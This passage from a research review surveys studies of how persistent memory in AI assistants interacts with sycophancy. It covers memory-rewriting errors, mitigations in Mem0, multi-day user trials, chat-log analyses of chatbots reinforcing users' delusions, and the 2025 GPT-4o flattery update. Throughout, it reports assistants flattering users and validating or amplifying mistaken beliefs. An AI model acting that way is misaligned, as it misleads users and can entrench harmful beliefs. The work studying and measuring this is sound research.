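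Newer models fail much less often overall. On Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8 percent for GPT-5.5 to 15.2 percent for GPT-6 Sol. Newer models challenge more claims and save fewer. But when they save a claim, their failure rate is 2.4 times as high as when they don't (40.8 against 16.8 percent). For their predecessors, the ratio was 1.6. As models get better at resisting a user within a conversation, a larger share of the remaining failures comes from memory.

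### Distortion through rewriting

Many systems periodically merge and condense their notes, so a memory can change after it is first stored. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, checked 400 memories against their source conversations and found that roughly a fifth lacked support, even after a search of the earlier history. In one case, a fictional user hoped to set up a sports academy and, separately, had supportive friends. According to the stored memory, she was already building the academy with her friends' support.

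They also followed memories through four rounds of rewriting. When first extracted, 15.8 percent of the memories written by a Gemma model misrepresented whether something was planned, uncertain or already true. By the fourth round, 78.1 percent did. For a Qwen model, the figure rose from 12.0 to 92.6 percent. Errors about when things happened increased almost as steeply.

If each round had independently added errors at the same rate as extraction, about 58 percent of Gemma's memories and 47 percent of Qwen's would have been wrong by the end. The errors seem to have built up faster than that. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts such acceleration in systems that discard the original text, because one mistake affects what the system retrieves for the next summary. Liu and Zhao say their figures show a trend but don't prove that rewriting caused it, since the set of memories and the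 settings also differed between rounds.

A more controlled experiment supports the same conclusion, although it tested lessons about solving puzzles, not beliefs about users. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could always solve without memory. They had it write notes from the correct solutions, then tested it on the same puzzles with those notes. When it wrote the notes from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle. When it revised them after each puzzle, its success rate fell to about half by the tenth round. The information was the same in both cases, so the repeated revision must have caused the decline.

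Rewriting could therefore make the assistant drift toward agreement even if the user doesn't change. Suppose the migraine user mentions the supplement only once. If "might be helping" has become "helps" by session six, and models respond to confident wording as they did in Kwon's test, the assistant will recommend the supplement more readily in session twelve than in session two. Mutual reinforcement could then begin if the user noticed the assistant's growing confidence, became more confident too, and said so.

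The evidence for the steps in this process comes from separate experiments. Liu and Zhao counted any change in status, including changes that made a settled fact sound uncertain, and they didn't measure whether answers became more agreeable with each round. Rewriting could also make a user's opinion so vague that it no longer affected anything.

### Warnings, objections and summaries

Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0, the most consistently sycophantic system in their tests. They used a multiple-choice version of LoCoMo to check whether each change made the system worse at recalling facts from long conversations.

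| Change to Mem0 | Sycophancy, moral | Sycophancy, science and medicine | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| Warn the model that memories may be misconceptions | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
| Include the assistant's messages in extraction | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
| Replace extraction with prose summaries | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

The warning helped least and was the only change that reduced recall. Other experiments suggest that warnings mostly make a model use its memory less, without making it better at telling good memories from bad. In tests by Zhan and colleagues, a general warning cut improper actions from 50.3 to 26.2 percent, but also cut proper ones from 49.4 to 26.1 percent. Kwon found that an "unverified" label had no effect on some models, and that an instruction to distrust the memory made all five models refuse to decide even when the memory was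 accurate. When Kwon also gave three of the models a reliable staff directory, they made the right decision every time. For the migraine user, looking up the trials might help more than a warning about memory.

Including the assistant's messages halved sycophancy on the moral questions, but the method was crude. The researchers relabelled everything the assistant had said as the user's words so that Mem0 would use it. The resulting memories describe a user with conflicting opinions. In one, the user prefers breaking up by text message but also believes it should happen in person, although the second view was the assistant's. Bensal and colleagues present this as a way to test the cause and don't recommend it for products. They think keeping both views and labelling them correctly would be more promising.

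Prose summaries worked best and were about as long as the memories they replaced. A typical one records that the user defended going to work with a cold and that the assistant warned about spreading illness. But the sycophancy tests used only one short conversation per user, and the summaries have no way to reconcile new information with old. The researchers expect the summaries to degrade over long histories as claims accumulate and contradict each other, and they don't suggest that products switch to them.

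Keeping the original conversations avoids some of this. In puzzle experiments by Zhang and colleagues, agents that could choose whether to condense their records tended to keep them raw, and were about twice as accurate as agents forced to condense everything. But the records keep growing, so the system still has to choose which parts to show the model.

### Checks, labels and corrections

Developers could also check each memory before the system saves it. Liu and Zhao tested this with three models, which let through 59 to 89 percent of the unsupported memories, depending on the model and method. Stricter checks can reject valid memories. When the models had to verify four additional details, all of them true, one model's acceptance of valid memories fell from 93.3 to 2.6 percent.

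Preserving the source when the system writes a memory looks more practical. Zhan and colleagues forced systems to save particular claims, and the systems overstated the authority of 55.8 percent of those from outside sources. Instructions to record the speaker, the uncertainty and any endorsement cut this to 9.9 percent, with almost no loss of content. In a further test, a model labeled every memory with its source, and improper actions fell from 16.9 percent to zero while the task success rate stayed at about 40 percent.

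Those labels control actions that are either allowed or forbidden, such as updating a customer's address, and let through anything the user states directly. An assistant would also need a category for things the user believes but may be wrong about. In *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose something close to this, with separate entries for raw evidence and the claims it supports. They tested it on factual recall, where it beat existing memory systems.

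Another option is to save less. In PASB, a strong instruction not to store the user's claims reduced the rate at which MiniMax-M3 saved them on Hermes-Agent from 22.8 to 14.2 percent. The rate of later failures fell from 35.3 to 29.3 percent, about the same as in sessions with no saved claim. Mao and colleagues didn't measure how much useful personalisation this removed.

Users can correct the record too, but timing seems to matter. In MIST, a retraction during the original conversation removed most of the effect. In PASB, the user retracted the claim after the agent had a chance to save it, and failures on questions in the same area fell by less than three points. Asking the agent to edit its notes cut failures by about six points, although around three-quarters of the saved claims were still in the files. Kwon saw a similar difference in a small test. When someone mentioned in the same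 session that Alice had lost her new role, both products updated the memory. When the change happened outside the recorded conversation, they kept the old statement with no sign that it was out of date, and the model approved about 70 percent of her requests. A user with migraines who learns about the chalk in April may therefore need to tell the assistant to change its notes from March.

Better storage would not remove memories that are accurate but misleading. In *Memadapter*, Ning and colleagues selected test cases in which every memory was correct and relevant, and accuracy fell from 96.0 percent without memory to 77.3 percent with it. Every answer that changed from right to wrong followed the memory. Their remedy leaves the stored memories unchanged and has the model work out, before answering, what each one can properly support. For example, a memory that the user is a cardiologist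 is a good reason to use technical language, but it has no bearing on which of two treatments the patient's test results favour.

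## Trials that follow users over days and weeks

Tests of stored memories and model answers cover only the assistant's half of the loop, so studying how users' beliefs change requires trials with people, preferably the same people over many sessions. Many trials of sycophantic chatbots last a single conversation, but they show how large the effect might be at the start of a longer trial.

### After one conversation

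In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict with another person and discuss it with a chatbot over eight turns. The chatbot either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. Afterwards, those who had talked to the endorsing version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

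In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had blamed them, then read a single reply. The gaps were larger, at 1.5 to 2 points for belief that they were in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for willingness to repair. People trusted the reply more if they thought a human had written it, but it swayed them about as much when they didn't.

These experiments had no neutral chatbot, so part of each gap may have come from the disapproving version making people doubt themselves. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to suspect this. In that study, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot, and the sycophantic one didn't make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The questions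 differed from those in the earlier experiments, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

Political attitudes seem harder to move. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, had 3,285 people talk briefly with chatbots about gun control, abortion, immigration or universal health care. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that a chatbot instructed to validate the user's opinion made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points, while one instructed to challenge the user made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme.

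The standard version of GPT-4o, which had no instructions about the user's opinion, did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had predicted it would. This fits Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that a chatbot imitating ChatGPT's usual style brought people with opposite leanings closer together. An ordinary assistant's flattery may therefore be too weak to harden political views in one sitting. Memory could change that if it made an ordinary assistant behave more like the validating one.

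Rathje and colleagues' last experiment examined what makes sycophantic conversations persuasive. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the experiment involved 1,183 people and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. Some of the chatbots supplied facts, and others only validated or disagreed. When both the sycophantic and the disagreeable chatbot supplied facts, attitudes became more extreme with the sycophantic one, but this did not happen when neither supplied facts. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. So for the migraine user, a one-sided list of encouraging studies would be more of a concern than "you know your own body".

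Participants also considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. People can't correct for a chatbot's bias if they don't notice it, and they may wrongly dismiss an honest objection as biased.

### Five days with and without memory

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, report a trial at Google DeepMind that varied memory directly. In the trial, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Each day had an assigned topic, such as setting boundaries or showing appreciation.

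The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three versions of the chatbot. The no-memory version kept nothing from one day to the next. The accumulated-memory version had a summary of all earlier conversations in its instructions, which a model rewrote after each day. The survey-profile version received the same description of the participant every day, based on a long questionnaire about personality, life events, hobbies and other details. The accumulated-memory version resembles an assistant that gradually learns about its user, while the survey-profile version resembles one that knows a lot from the start.

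This is close to the comparison needed to detect drift, but the daily questions covered how people saw the chatbot and its advice, not how much the chatbot agreed with them.

The table below gives effect sizes (Cohen's *d*) for the daily measures, which express changes in standard deviations. Akbulut and colleagues used the variation left after their statistical model accounted for stable differences between people, so these figures may be larger than ordinary effect sizes. A dagger marks statistically significant results.

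| Daily measure | Change per session without memory | Additional change per session with accumulated memory | Additional change per session with survey profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | 0.19† | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Chatbot's competence | 0.15† | Not significant | Not significant |
| Chatbot's usefulness | 0.12† | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Depth and intimacy of the conversation | 0.12† | 0.04 | −0.01 |
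| Readiness to take its advice | 0.08† | 0.02 | 0.05† |
| Appropriateness of its replies | 0.00 | Not significant | Not significant |

Repeated use drove most of these changes, whether or not the chatbot had any information about the user. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points per session, or 0.6 points from the first day to the fifth. Averaged over the trial, the group with accumulated memory felt only 0.025 points closer to the chatbot than the group without memory.

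If the study had included only people whose chatbot had memory, the researchers could easily have credited memory for the day-to-day rises in closeness, perceived competence and readiness to take advice. But the study had no group that didn't use a chatbot, so the rises could partly reflect the order of the topics or the effect of answering the same questionnaire five days in a row.

Surprisingly, after the first session, people in both personalised groups were less ready to take the chatbot's advice than people whose chatbot had no memory, by 0.35 standard deviations with accumulated memory and 0.41 with the survey profile. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may seem intrusive if it appears to know people before they have built rapport with it. That can't explain the result for accumulated memory, because on the first day the chatbot had nothing to remember. The researchers acknowledge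 in a note that it already had instructions for personalising its replies, and that these may have caused the difference.

The experiment by Jain and colleagues had the same difficulty, since its student profiles came with a prompt to personalise. A trial of memory needs to give both groups the same instructions, or include a group that gets the instructions without the memories. The reported trends imply that by the fifth day the gap in readiness to take advice had halved for the survey profile, from 0.39 to about 0.19 points, but had narrowed only from 0.34 to about 0.26 with accumulated memory.

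People also revealed more to the chatbot with accumulated memory, though they didn't report doing so. The researchers counted the personal opinions, experiences, feelings and facts that participants shared in their messages. The count rose in every group, but it rose by 0.08 standard deviations more per session with accumulated memory. Over the whole trial, people shared an average of 3.34 items with accumulated memory and 3.04 without memory, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction. If the pattern is real, it could help a loop develop, because a system that encourages disclosure has more opinions to store.

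The researchers measured a wider range of outcomes at the end of the trial. The effect sizes below compare each personalised group with the group without memory.

| Final measure | Accumulated memory | Survey profile |
|---|---|---|
| Felt that the chatbot knew them and personalised its replies | 0.67† | 0.79† |
| Accepted impossible suggestions | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Accepted plausible suggestions | 0.17† | 0.10 |
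| Comfort asking chatbots for advice | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| Comfort asking friends for advice | Not significant | 0.25 |
| Comfort asking experts for advice | Not significant | 0.29† |
| Acceptable to seek advice from chatbots | −0.23† | −0.16† |
| Acceptable to seek care from chatbots | −0.16† | −0.03 |
| Acceptable to seek friendship from chatbots | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Acceptable to share intimate information with AI | −0.09 | −0.11 |
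| Overall self-disclosure, as reported by participants | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Regret about sharing information or about decisions | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Found the chatbot creepy | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Found the chatbot friendly, kind and pleasant | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| Confidence in their own abilities | −0.09 | 0.00 |

To measure reliance, the researchers asked participants to suggest alternative uses for a household item and told them that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers. Some of the AI's suggestions were impossible, and neither form of personalisation made people significantly more likely to accept them. People with accumulated memory accepted, on average, about half a plausible suggestion more than people without memory, but accepting a plausible suggestion isn't over-reliance. This was also one of several exploratory results that the researchers didn't correct for multiple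 comparisons.

After five days, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. Akbulut and colleagues report that comfort with human advisers fell among participants whose chatbot had no memory and among those whose chatbot accumulated memory, but not among those whose chatbot used a survey profile. They suggest that a chatbot using a large file of personal data seems more like a machine than one that recalls yesterday's conversation, and so less like a substitute for a person. However, comfort also fell when the chatbot recalled nothing, so human-like recall can't be the only cause.

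Across the three groups combined, people became more accepting of seeking advice, care and friendship from chatbots during the trial, but both personalised groups ended up less accepting of seeking advice than the group whose chatbot had no memory. Memory generally did little in this trial to increase people's reliance on the chatbot or attachment to it. The researchers designed the trial to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so they could have missed smaller effects.

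The trial does not show whether memory strengthens beliefs, because participants discussed a new topic each day and the researchers did not ask how sure they were of a particular view before and after. The researchers also leave the combination of sycophancy and personalisation to future work. They warn that a chatbot that tailors its advice to a user's outlook could compound the effects of both.

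A longer trial that varied memory also found mostly null results. This 2025 study by Kirk and colleagues, as described by Akbulut and colleagues, mainly tested chatbots that sought a relationship with the user to different degrees. As a secondary factor, some of the chatbots could access earlier conversations. This access had no effect on people's social and emotional health or on how appealing they found the chatbot, but it made them more likely to see the AI as a friend instead of a tool and to think that AI in general is conscious.

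That second result concerns a belief, though not one the user brought to the conversation. It also raises the possibility that memory could increase *w* without making the assistant any more agreeable, if people give a friend's opinion more weight than a tool's. The advice experiments couldn't test this, but Akbulut and colleagues' results on readiness to take advice are evidence against it, at least over five days.

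### Three weeks of agreement without memory

Ibrahim and colleagues held the assistant's sycophancy steady for three weeks to see whether its effects on people would build up. Of the 1,364 Americans in the trial, those who used a chatbot were asked to complete four conversations a week, and a comparison group completed only the surveys at the beginning and end.

In each conversation, participants discussed a personal problem chosen from 16 prompts, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers wrote the prompts around questionable choices, where uncritical support could do some harm. All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o. The sycophantic version supported the user's views, the challenging version questioned them, and the neutral version presented several perspectives. A second model call removed any validating language from the neutral version's replies.

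The chatbots kept nothing from earlier conversations, yet people felt increasingly understood by both the sycophantic and the neutral one. The sycophantic chatbot scored higher from the start, and its score rose faster. Rapport can therefore grow without memory, so a study that found growing rapport between users and an assistant with memory would need a comparison group to show that memory had added anything.

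Participants rated how certain they were of their perspective after each session, and these ratings stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. People who used the sycophantic chatbot were more certain than those who used the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than those who used the neutral one. In a separate one-session experiment with 391 people, however, participants rated the sycophantic chatbot 0.39 standard deviations higher than the neutral one for giving them confidence and clarity about what to do next.

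The flat ratings are the best evidence so far against the idea that repeated flattery makes people steadily surer of themselves, but they don't rule out mutual reinforcement. Participants could discuss a friendship in one session and their sleep in the next, so the ratings didn't track one belief across all twelve sessions. The chatbot also kept no memory between sessions, so the trial couldn't test the part of the loop that depends on persistent memory.

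The sycophantic chatbot did affect people's relationships. The outcomes below compare it with the neutral chatbot.

| Outcome | Effect of the sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over the chatbot for advice | Smaller by 0.37 points out of 7 (*d* = 0.19) |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 (*d* = 0.20 lower) |
| Extent to which people felt better understood by humans than by the chatbot | 0.13 against 0.56 points (*d* = 0.25 smaller) |
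| Time spent with others | No significant difference |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference |
| Intellectual humility | No significant difference |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No significant difference |

Where people wanted to seek advice shifted early, and the shift lasted for the three weeks. In the terms used for assistants, it resembles a level effect more than drift. In a statistical analysis of possible pathways, feeling understood accounted for 59 percent of the shift, while certainty didn't help explain it. This doesn't prove that feeling understood caused the shift, because the researchers didn't randomly vary how understood people felt.

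If people turn to friends less often, they may hear fewer objections to a mistaken belief. The migraine user's sister might point out that the headaches have come back, even if the assistant never does. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't directly test whether people hear fewer objections, and their participants spent as much time with other people as before.

The two longer trials had different results on how people's views of a chatbot change with use. In Akbulut and colleagues' trial, perceived usefulness and readiness to take advice rose over five days. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, feeling understood was the only session measure that rose. Some of the increases in the five-day trial may have come from people getting used to the chatbot, an effect that would level off in a longer trial. But the topics and chatbots also differed, so these two trials aren't enough to tell whether this explains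 the different results.

### Asking for a verdict

In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) used logs from the three-week trial to study what people asked the chatbots for. They counted a message as an "oracle" request if it asked the model to interpret a personal situation, judge it, make a decision or write a personal message for the user. "Am I being unreasonable for setting this boundary?" is an oracle request, but asking what different people might think about the boundary isn't, because the user still has to make the judgement.

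A language model sorted 95,405 messages from 1,015 participants. Oracle requests made up 5.4 percent of messages to the sycophantic chatbot, 5.5 percent to the challenging one and 4.4 percent to the neutral one. Participants were randomly assigned to the chatbots, so the chatbots' behaviour probably caused this difference. Agreement alone can't explain it, because the challenging chatbot had the same effect. A chatbot that takes a side, for or against the user, may encourage people to ask it for more verdicts.

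The trend over sessions was practically identical for all three chatbots (*p* = 0.99), so there was no sign that people who received constant agreement came to ask for verdicts faster than the others. This analysis measured users' requests, not whether the chatbots' replies became more agreeable.

### Whether people prefer sycophantic assistants

People who prefer agreeable assistants reward agreement in the ratings that companies use to train models, and they may also return to those assistants more often. In the live conversations studied by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, people who talked to the endorsing chatbot trusted it more than others trusted the disapproving one, and they were 13 percent more willing to use it again.

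Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly with each of three unlabelled chatbots, then pick the one they most wanted to continue with. Just over half (54.6 percent) picked the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected from an even split. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

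Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested whether people want more agreement than ordinary assistants already provide. They had 200 Americans discuss three policy questions, including one about a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had no special instructions. The other three were told, respectively, to put accuracy before agreement, to be gently supportive, and to validate the user even if that meant being less accurate.

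| Version | Agreed with the user's stated view on one benchmark | Final accuracy when a simulated user kept objecting | Discussions after which the participant was less confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% | 13.9% |
| No special instructions | 71.7% | 59.6% | 3.6% |
| Gently supportive | — | 44.7% | 7.0% |
| Strongly validating | 89.5% | 8.7% | 9.7% |

(On the benchmark in the first column, a model that ignored the user's view would agree about half the time.)

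People rated the accuracy-first version about 0.7 to 0.8 points lower for respect than each of the others, on a five-point scale, and 0.5 to 0.6 points lower for satisfaction. But they didn't rate the two sycophantic versions significantly higher than the version without special instructions. People may be content with the agreement they already get, and a more sycophantic assistant may not please them more.

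This is compatible with the choices in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, whose neutral chatbot used no validating language and so was probably less agreeable than an ordinary assistant. Neither study fully separates agreement from tone. Naveed and Fain say that participants may have objected to how the accuracy-first version expressed disagreement, rather than to the disagreement itself. A warmer assistant that still corrected its users might do better.

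The chatbot's approach had less effect on opinions. Participants changed their rating of the policy in 36 to 39 percent of discussions, with no significant difference between the versions. Their confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points out of five across the study, again with no significant difference. A user who feels surer after a conversation may have thought the question through rather than been flattered.

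Participants were more likely to lose confidence after talking with the accuracy-first version than after talking with the one without special instructions. The overall test for differences among the four versions fell just short of significance after correction, and each version had only about 50 users. Still, the pattern resembles the guessing-game experiment by Batista and Griffiths, in which the default chatbot's main effect was to prevent doubts people would otherwise have had.

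Preferences may also matter less over time than these choices suggest. In the three-week trial, people assigned to the challenging chatbot were not significantly more likely to drop out than those assigned to the sycophantic one. However, they were paid to finish, and might have switched if they had been free to choose their assistant.

### What the trials measured

Researchers have tested memory, long use and political belief in separate trials, but not all together. Thaler and Wang's planned trial will vary memory and measure political forecasts, but within a single session. In the table below, the row for Kirk and colleagues is based on descriptions by Akbulut and colleagues and by Ibrahim and colleagues, who say the trial lasted about as long as their own. Ibrahim and colleagues checked a sample of conversations to confirm that their chatbots behaved as intended, but they didn't report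 how agreement changed from session to session.

| Trial | Varied memory | Lasted beyond a week | Measured users' factual or political beliefs | Measured the assistant's agreement over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng, Lee and colleagues | No | No, one session | No, judgements of their own conduct | No |
| Rathje and colleagues | No | No, one session | Yes, political attitudes | No |
| Naveed and Fain | No | No, one session | Yes, policy opinions | No |
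| Akbulut and colleagues | Yes | No, five days | No | No |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | No, chats reset | Yes, three weeks | No, general certainty only | No |
| Kirk and colleagues | Yes | Yes | None described | None described |

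## Evidence from chat logs and deployed assistants

None of the trials followed one firmly held belief through months of conversation. Researchers can do this with chat logs, because some people have discussed the same idea with an assistant in thousands of messages. But nobody assigned these people to their assistants at random, so the logs are better evidence of what happened than of what caused it.

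### Nineteen people who reported harm

Mehta, Moore and colleagues collected 390,447 messages from the chats of 19 people for *The Dynamics of Delusion*. The participants came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that AI chatbots have harmed them, or through media contacts. At least ten had mostly used GPT-4o. Many of the delusions were about the chatbot being sentient, and many participants believed pseudoscientific theories with mystical themes.

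The researchers used a language model to flag messages that endorsed a delusion, which they defined as apparent belief in something impossible or highly implausible. Jokes, fiction and hypotheticals didn't count. The model flagged 15.3 percent of the users' messages and 28.6 percent of the chatbots' messages. But when compared with the most common verdict of three human raters, about a quarter of the flagged chatbot messages and a third of the flagged user messages were false alarms. The raters agreed with each other only moderately.

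A delusional message can affect what the other speaker writes next, and also what the same speaker writes next. That gives four paths of influence: user to chatbot, chatbot to user, and each speaker to themselves. In the researchers' statistical model, every delusional message adds one unit of influence to a path, and the influence fades by a fixed proportion each time the affected speaker writes a message. If *z* is the influence on a path and *u* is the number of new delusional messages, then

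*z* → *e*^(−λ) × (*z* + *u*)

The decay rate λ sets the half-life, the number of turns by the affected speaker after which half of the influence is gone. Influence builds up if delusional messages arrive faster than it fades. A coefficient β converts *z* into a change in the log-odds that the speaker's message endorses a delusion.

The first two columns of figures below give the estimates for a typical participant. The other three are calculated from them and show how much a single delusional message directly multiplies the odds that the affected speaker's next three messages are delusional.

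| Path | Coefficient β | Half-life in turns | Next message | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 3.51 | × 1.32 | × 1.06 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.70 | × 1.25 | × 1.10 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 2.60 | × 2.07 | × 1.74 |
| User to themselves | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 2.13 | × 1.76 | × 1.53 |

The coefficient of 5.68 overstates the user's influence on the chatbot's reply, because more than three-quarters of the effect has faded by the time the chatbot replies. With no recent delusional messages, a typical participant's chatbot had about a 7 percent chance of endorsing a delusion. One delusional message from the user raised that to about 21 percent. One from the chatbot raised the user's chance from about 5 to 8 percent. By the third message, the chatbot's effect on the user is larger than the user's effect on the chatbot, although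 both are small.

Over a whole conversation, the chatbot's influence on itself mattered most because it lasted long enough to accumulate. Averaged over the logs, it added 1.09 to the log-odds of a delusional message, while the other paths of influence each added between 0.24 and 0.39. It multiplied the odds more than sevenfold for about a quarter of the chatbots' messages, while the users' influence on themselves did so for less than 3 percent of theirs. A chatbot that stopped mirroring its user might therefore still keep a delusion going by staying consistent with its earlier messages.

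To test whether influence ran both ways, the researchers removed the path from chatbot to user and fitted the model again. It fitted significantly worse (χ² = 2,988, with three degrees of freedom). But with about 181,000 user messages, even a slight improvement in prediction would be statistically significant, and including the path made each observed label only about 0.8 percent more probable on average. The estimated influence is more informative than the test. For 30 percent of user messages, the chatbot's earlier messages had multiplied the odds of a delusion by more than 1.65.

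### Prediction, cause and memory

These findings have an advantage over the simulated conversations about paranoia because real people, not a language model, wrote the user's messages. But the researchers only tested for Granger causality, which means that one speaker's messages help to predict the other's after allowing for what the other had already written. Despite the name, this doesn't prove that one speaker's messages caused the other's.

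Suppose a user watches a video about machines becoming conscious and spends the evening discussing it with a chatbot. Both might write delusional messages for hours and ordinary ones the next day. Each side's messages would then help to predict the other's, even if the chatbot's replies had no effect on what the user believed. The labelling could strengthen this pattern, because the labelling model read the three preceding messages for context and may have been more likely to flag a reply if the other speaker had just written something delusional.

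The researchers considered it unethical to provoke delusions in an experiment, so better causal evidence may have to come from studies of milder beliefs. Their sample also consists of people who had severe episodes and donated their chats to a study of harm. It leaves out people who told a chatbot a strange theory, got an enthusiastic reply and soon forgot about it. The estimates therefore don't measure how common such loops are among ordinary users, such as the students who donated two weeks of chats to Jain and colleagues.

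The study also does not isolate the effect of persistent memory, because its model resets all influence to zero at the start of each conversation. If an assistant's memory did carry a delusion into the next chat, the effect would probably appear in the model as part of that chatbot's usual rate of delusional messages.

Whether the strongest path, the chatbot's influence on itself, can continue from one chat to the next depends on what the memory system keeps. In September 2025 the programmer Simon Willison noted that ChatGPT's memory of past chats left out the model's own replies. He found this reassuring because a conversation that had gone wrong would be less likely to affect a new chat. In that version, the chatbot's influence on itself would largely have ended with the conversation, though the user's own delusional messages could still carry over. But in the MIST experiments, memory systems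 that ignored the assistant's side of a conversation also lost the assistant's objections. OpenAI has since redesigned ChatGPT's memory, so it may no longer leave out the model's replies.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including attempts to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used in training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

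OpenAI also said it had seen cases in which user memory made the effects of sycophancy worse, "although we don't have evidence that it broadly increases it." This describes a level effect in some cases, and OpenAI gave no figures or examples. The lack of evidence for a broad increase is less reassuring than it sounds, because OpenAI admits in the same post that it had no pre-release tests tracking sycophancy. Both statements are consistent with the mixed results that Jain and colleagues got from memory profiles later that year.

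The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. It has since promised to include sycophancy in its pre-release tests. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction and to introduce more personalisation. According to a passage that Willison quotes, OpenAI "did not fully account for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time". Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a quick thumbs-up, but a user can be satisfied for years with an assistant that confirms a mistaken belief.

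Researchers would have trouble using the episode to study memory, even with a complete set of chats from that spring, because OpenAI also gave ChatGPT the ability to draw on past chats in April 2025. Anyone comparing a user's chats from March with those from the end of April might attribute flattery to the new memory when it came from the new model. Users who had switched memory off would have provided a useful comparison.

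### What developers have published since

Anthropic released memory to business customers first, in September 2025. In *Bringing memory to teams at work*, the company acknowledged that memory "introduces new safety considerations" and promised more testing before a wider release. It extended the feature to individual subscribers in October, after testing whether memory would reinforce harmful patterns, lead to "over-accommodation" or help users get around safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025).

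Axios describes the testing as confirmation that memory wouldn't do these things. But Engadget's *Claude can now compartmentalize as part of a major memory upgrade* quotes Anthropic as saying that the tests found responses that needed refinement, and that it made "targeted adjustments to how memory functions". This suggests that the concern wasn't purely theoretical, though the quoted statement doesn't specify which tests found the problems, how often they occurred or what changed.

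Google gives examples of Gemini's faults but doesn't report how often they occur. Besides the coffee-shop itineraries, Venkatachary warns that the model can miss a major change in someone's life and suggest an anniversary dinner with a former partner. Most of the examples involve mistaken facts or exaggerated tastes. A user would probably notice the mistake in the dinner suggestion, but an answer that leans toward an opinion they already hold is easier to miss.

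None of OpenAI's published tests of its 2026 memory system measures sycophancy, but the company does test longer conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes tests that check every reply the model gives to simulated users who talk at length about mental health, self-harm or emotional reliance. This is better than judging one reply, because some problems only emerge in long exchanges. But the score is the share of replies that comply with OpenAI's safety policies, and an assistant might tell the migraine user every month that the supplement works without ever violating those policies.

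### What ChatGPT saved about its users

Researchers outside the companies have studied memory by asking users to donate their data. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 80 ChatGPT users, mainly from Europe and the United States, who had obtained their chat histories under European data-protection law. The histories of 65 users contained 2,050 memory entries in total.

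This is the audit behind CJR's figure of 96 percent for memories created without a user's request. The researchers searched the message that triggered each entry for words such as "remember", "store" and "save", so they may have missed requests worded differently. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), a larger audit, used a method that also allowed for typing errors and several languages. It classified 95 percent of 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan as automatic. OpenAI's documentation said that ChatGPT might save useful details unprompted. Still, a user who never asks the assistant to remember anything can accumulate a long record.

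Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the entries. About 28 percent included personal data, such as a name, and 7 percent included data in the categories that European law protects most strictly, usually health. These shares are approximate, because human annotators agreed with the model's classification of personal data only 74 percent of the time. Just over half of the entries (52 percent) described the user's state of mind. Most of those recorded desires, while 11 percent of them, or about 6 percent of all entries, recorded beliefs, including values and views of oneself.

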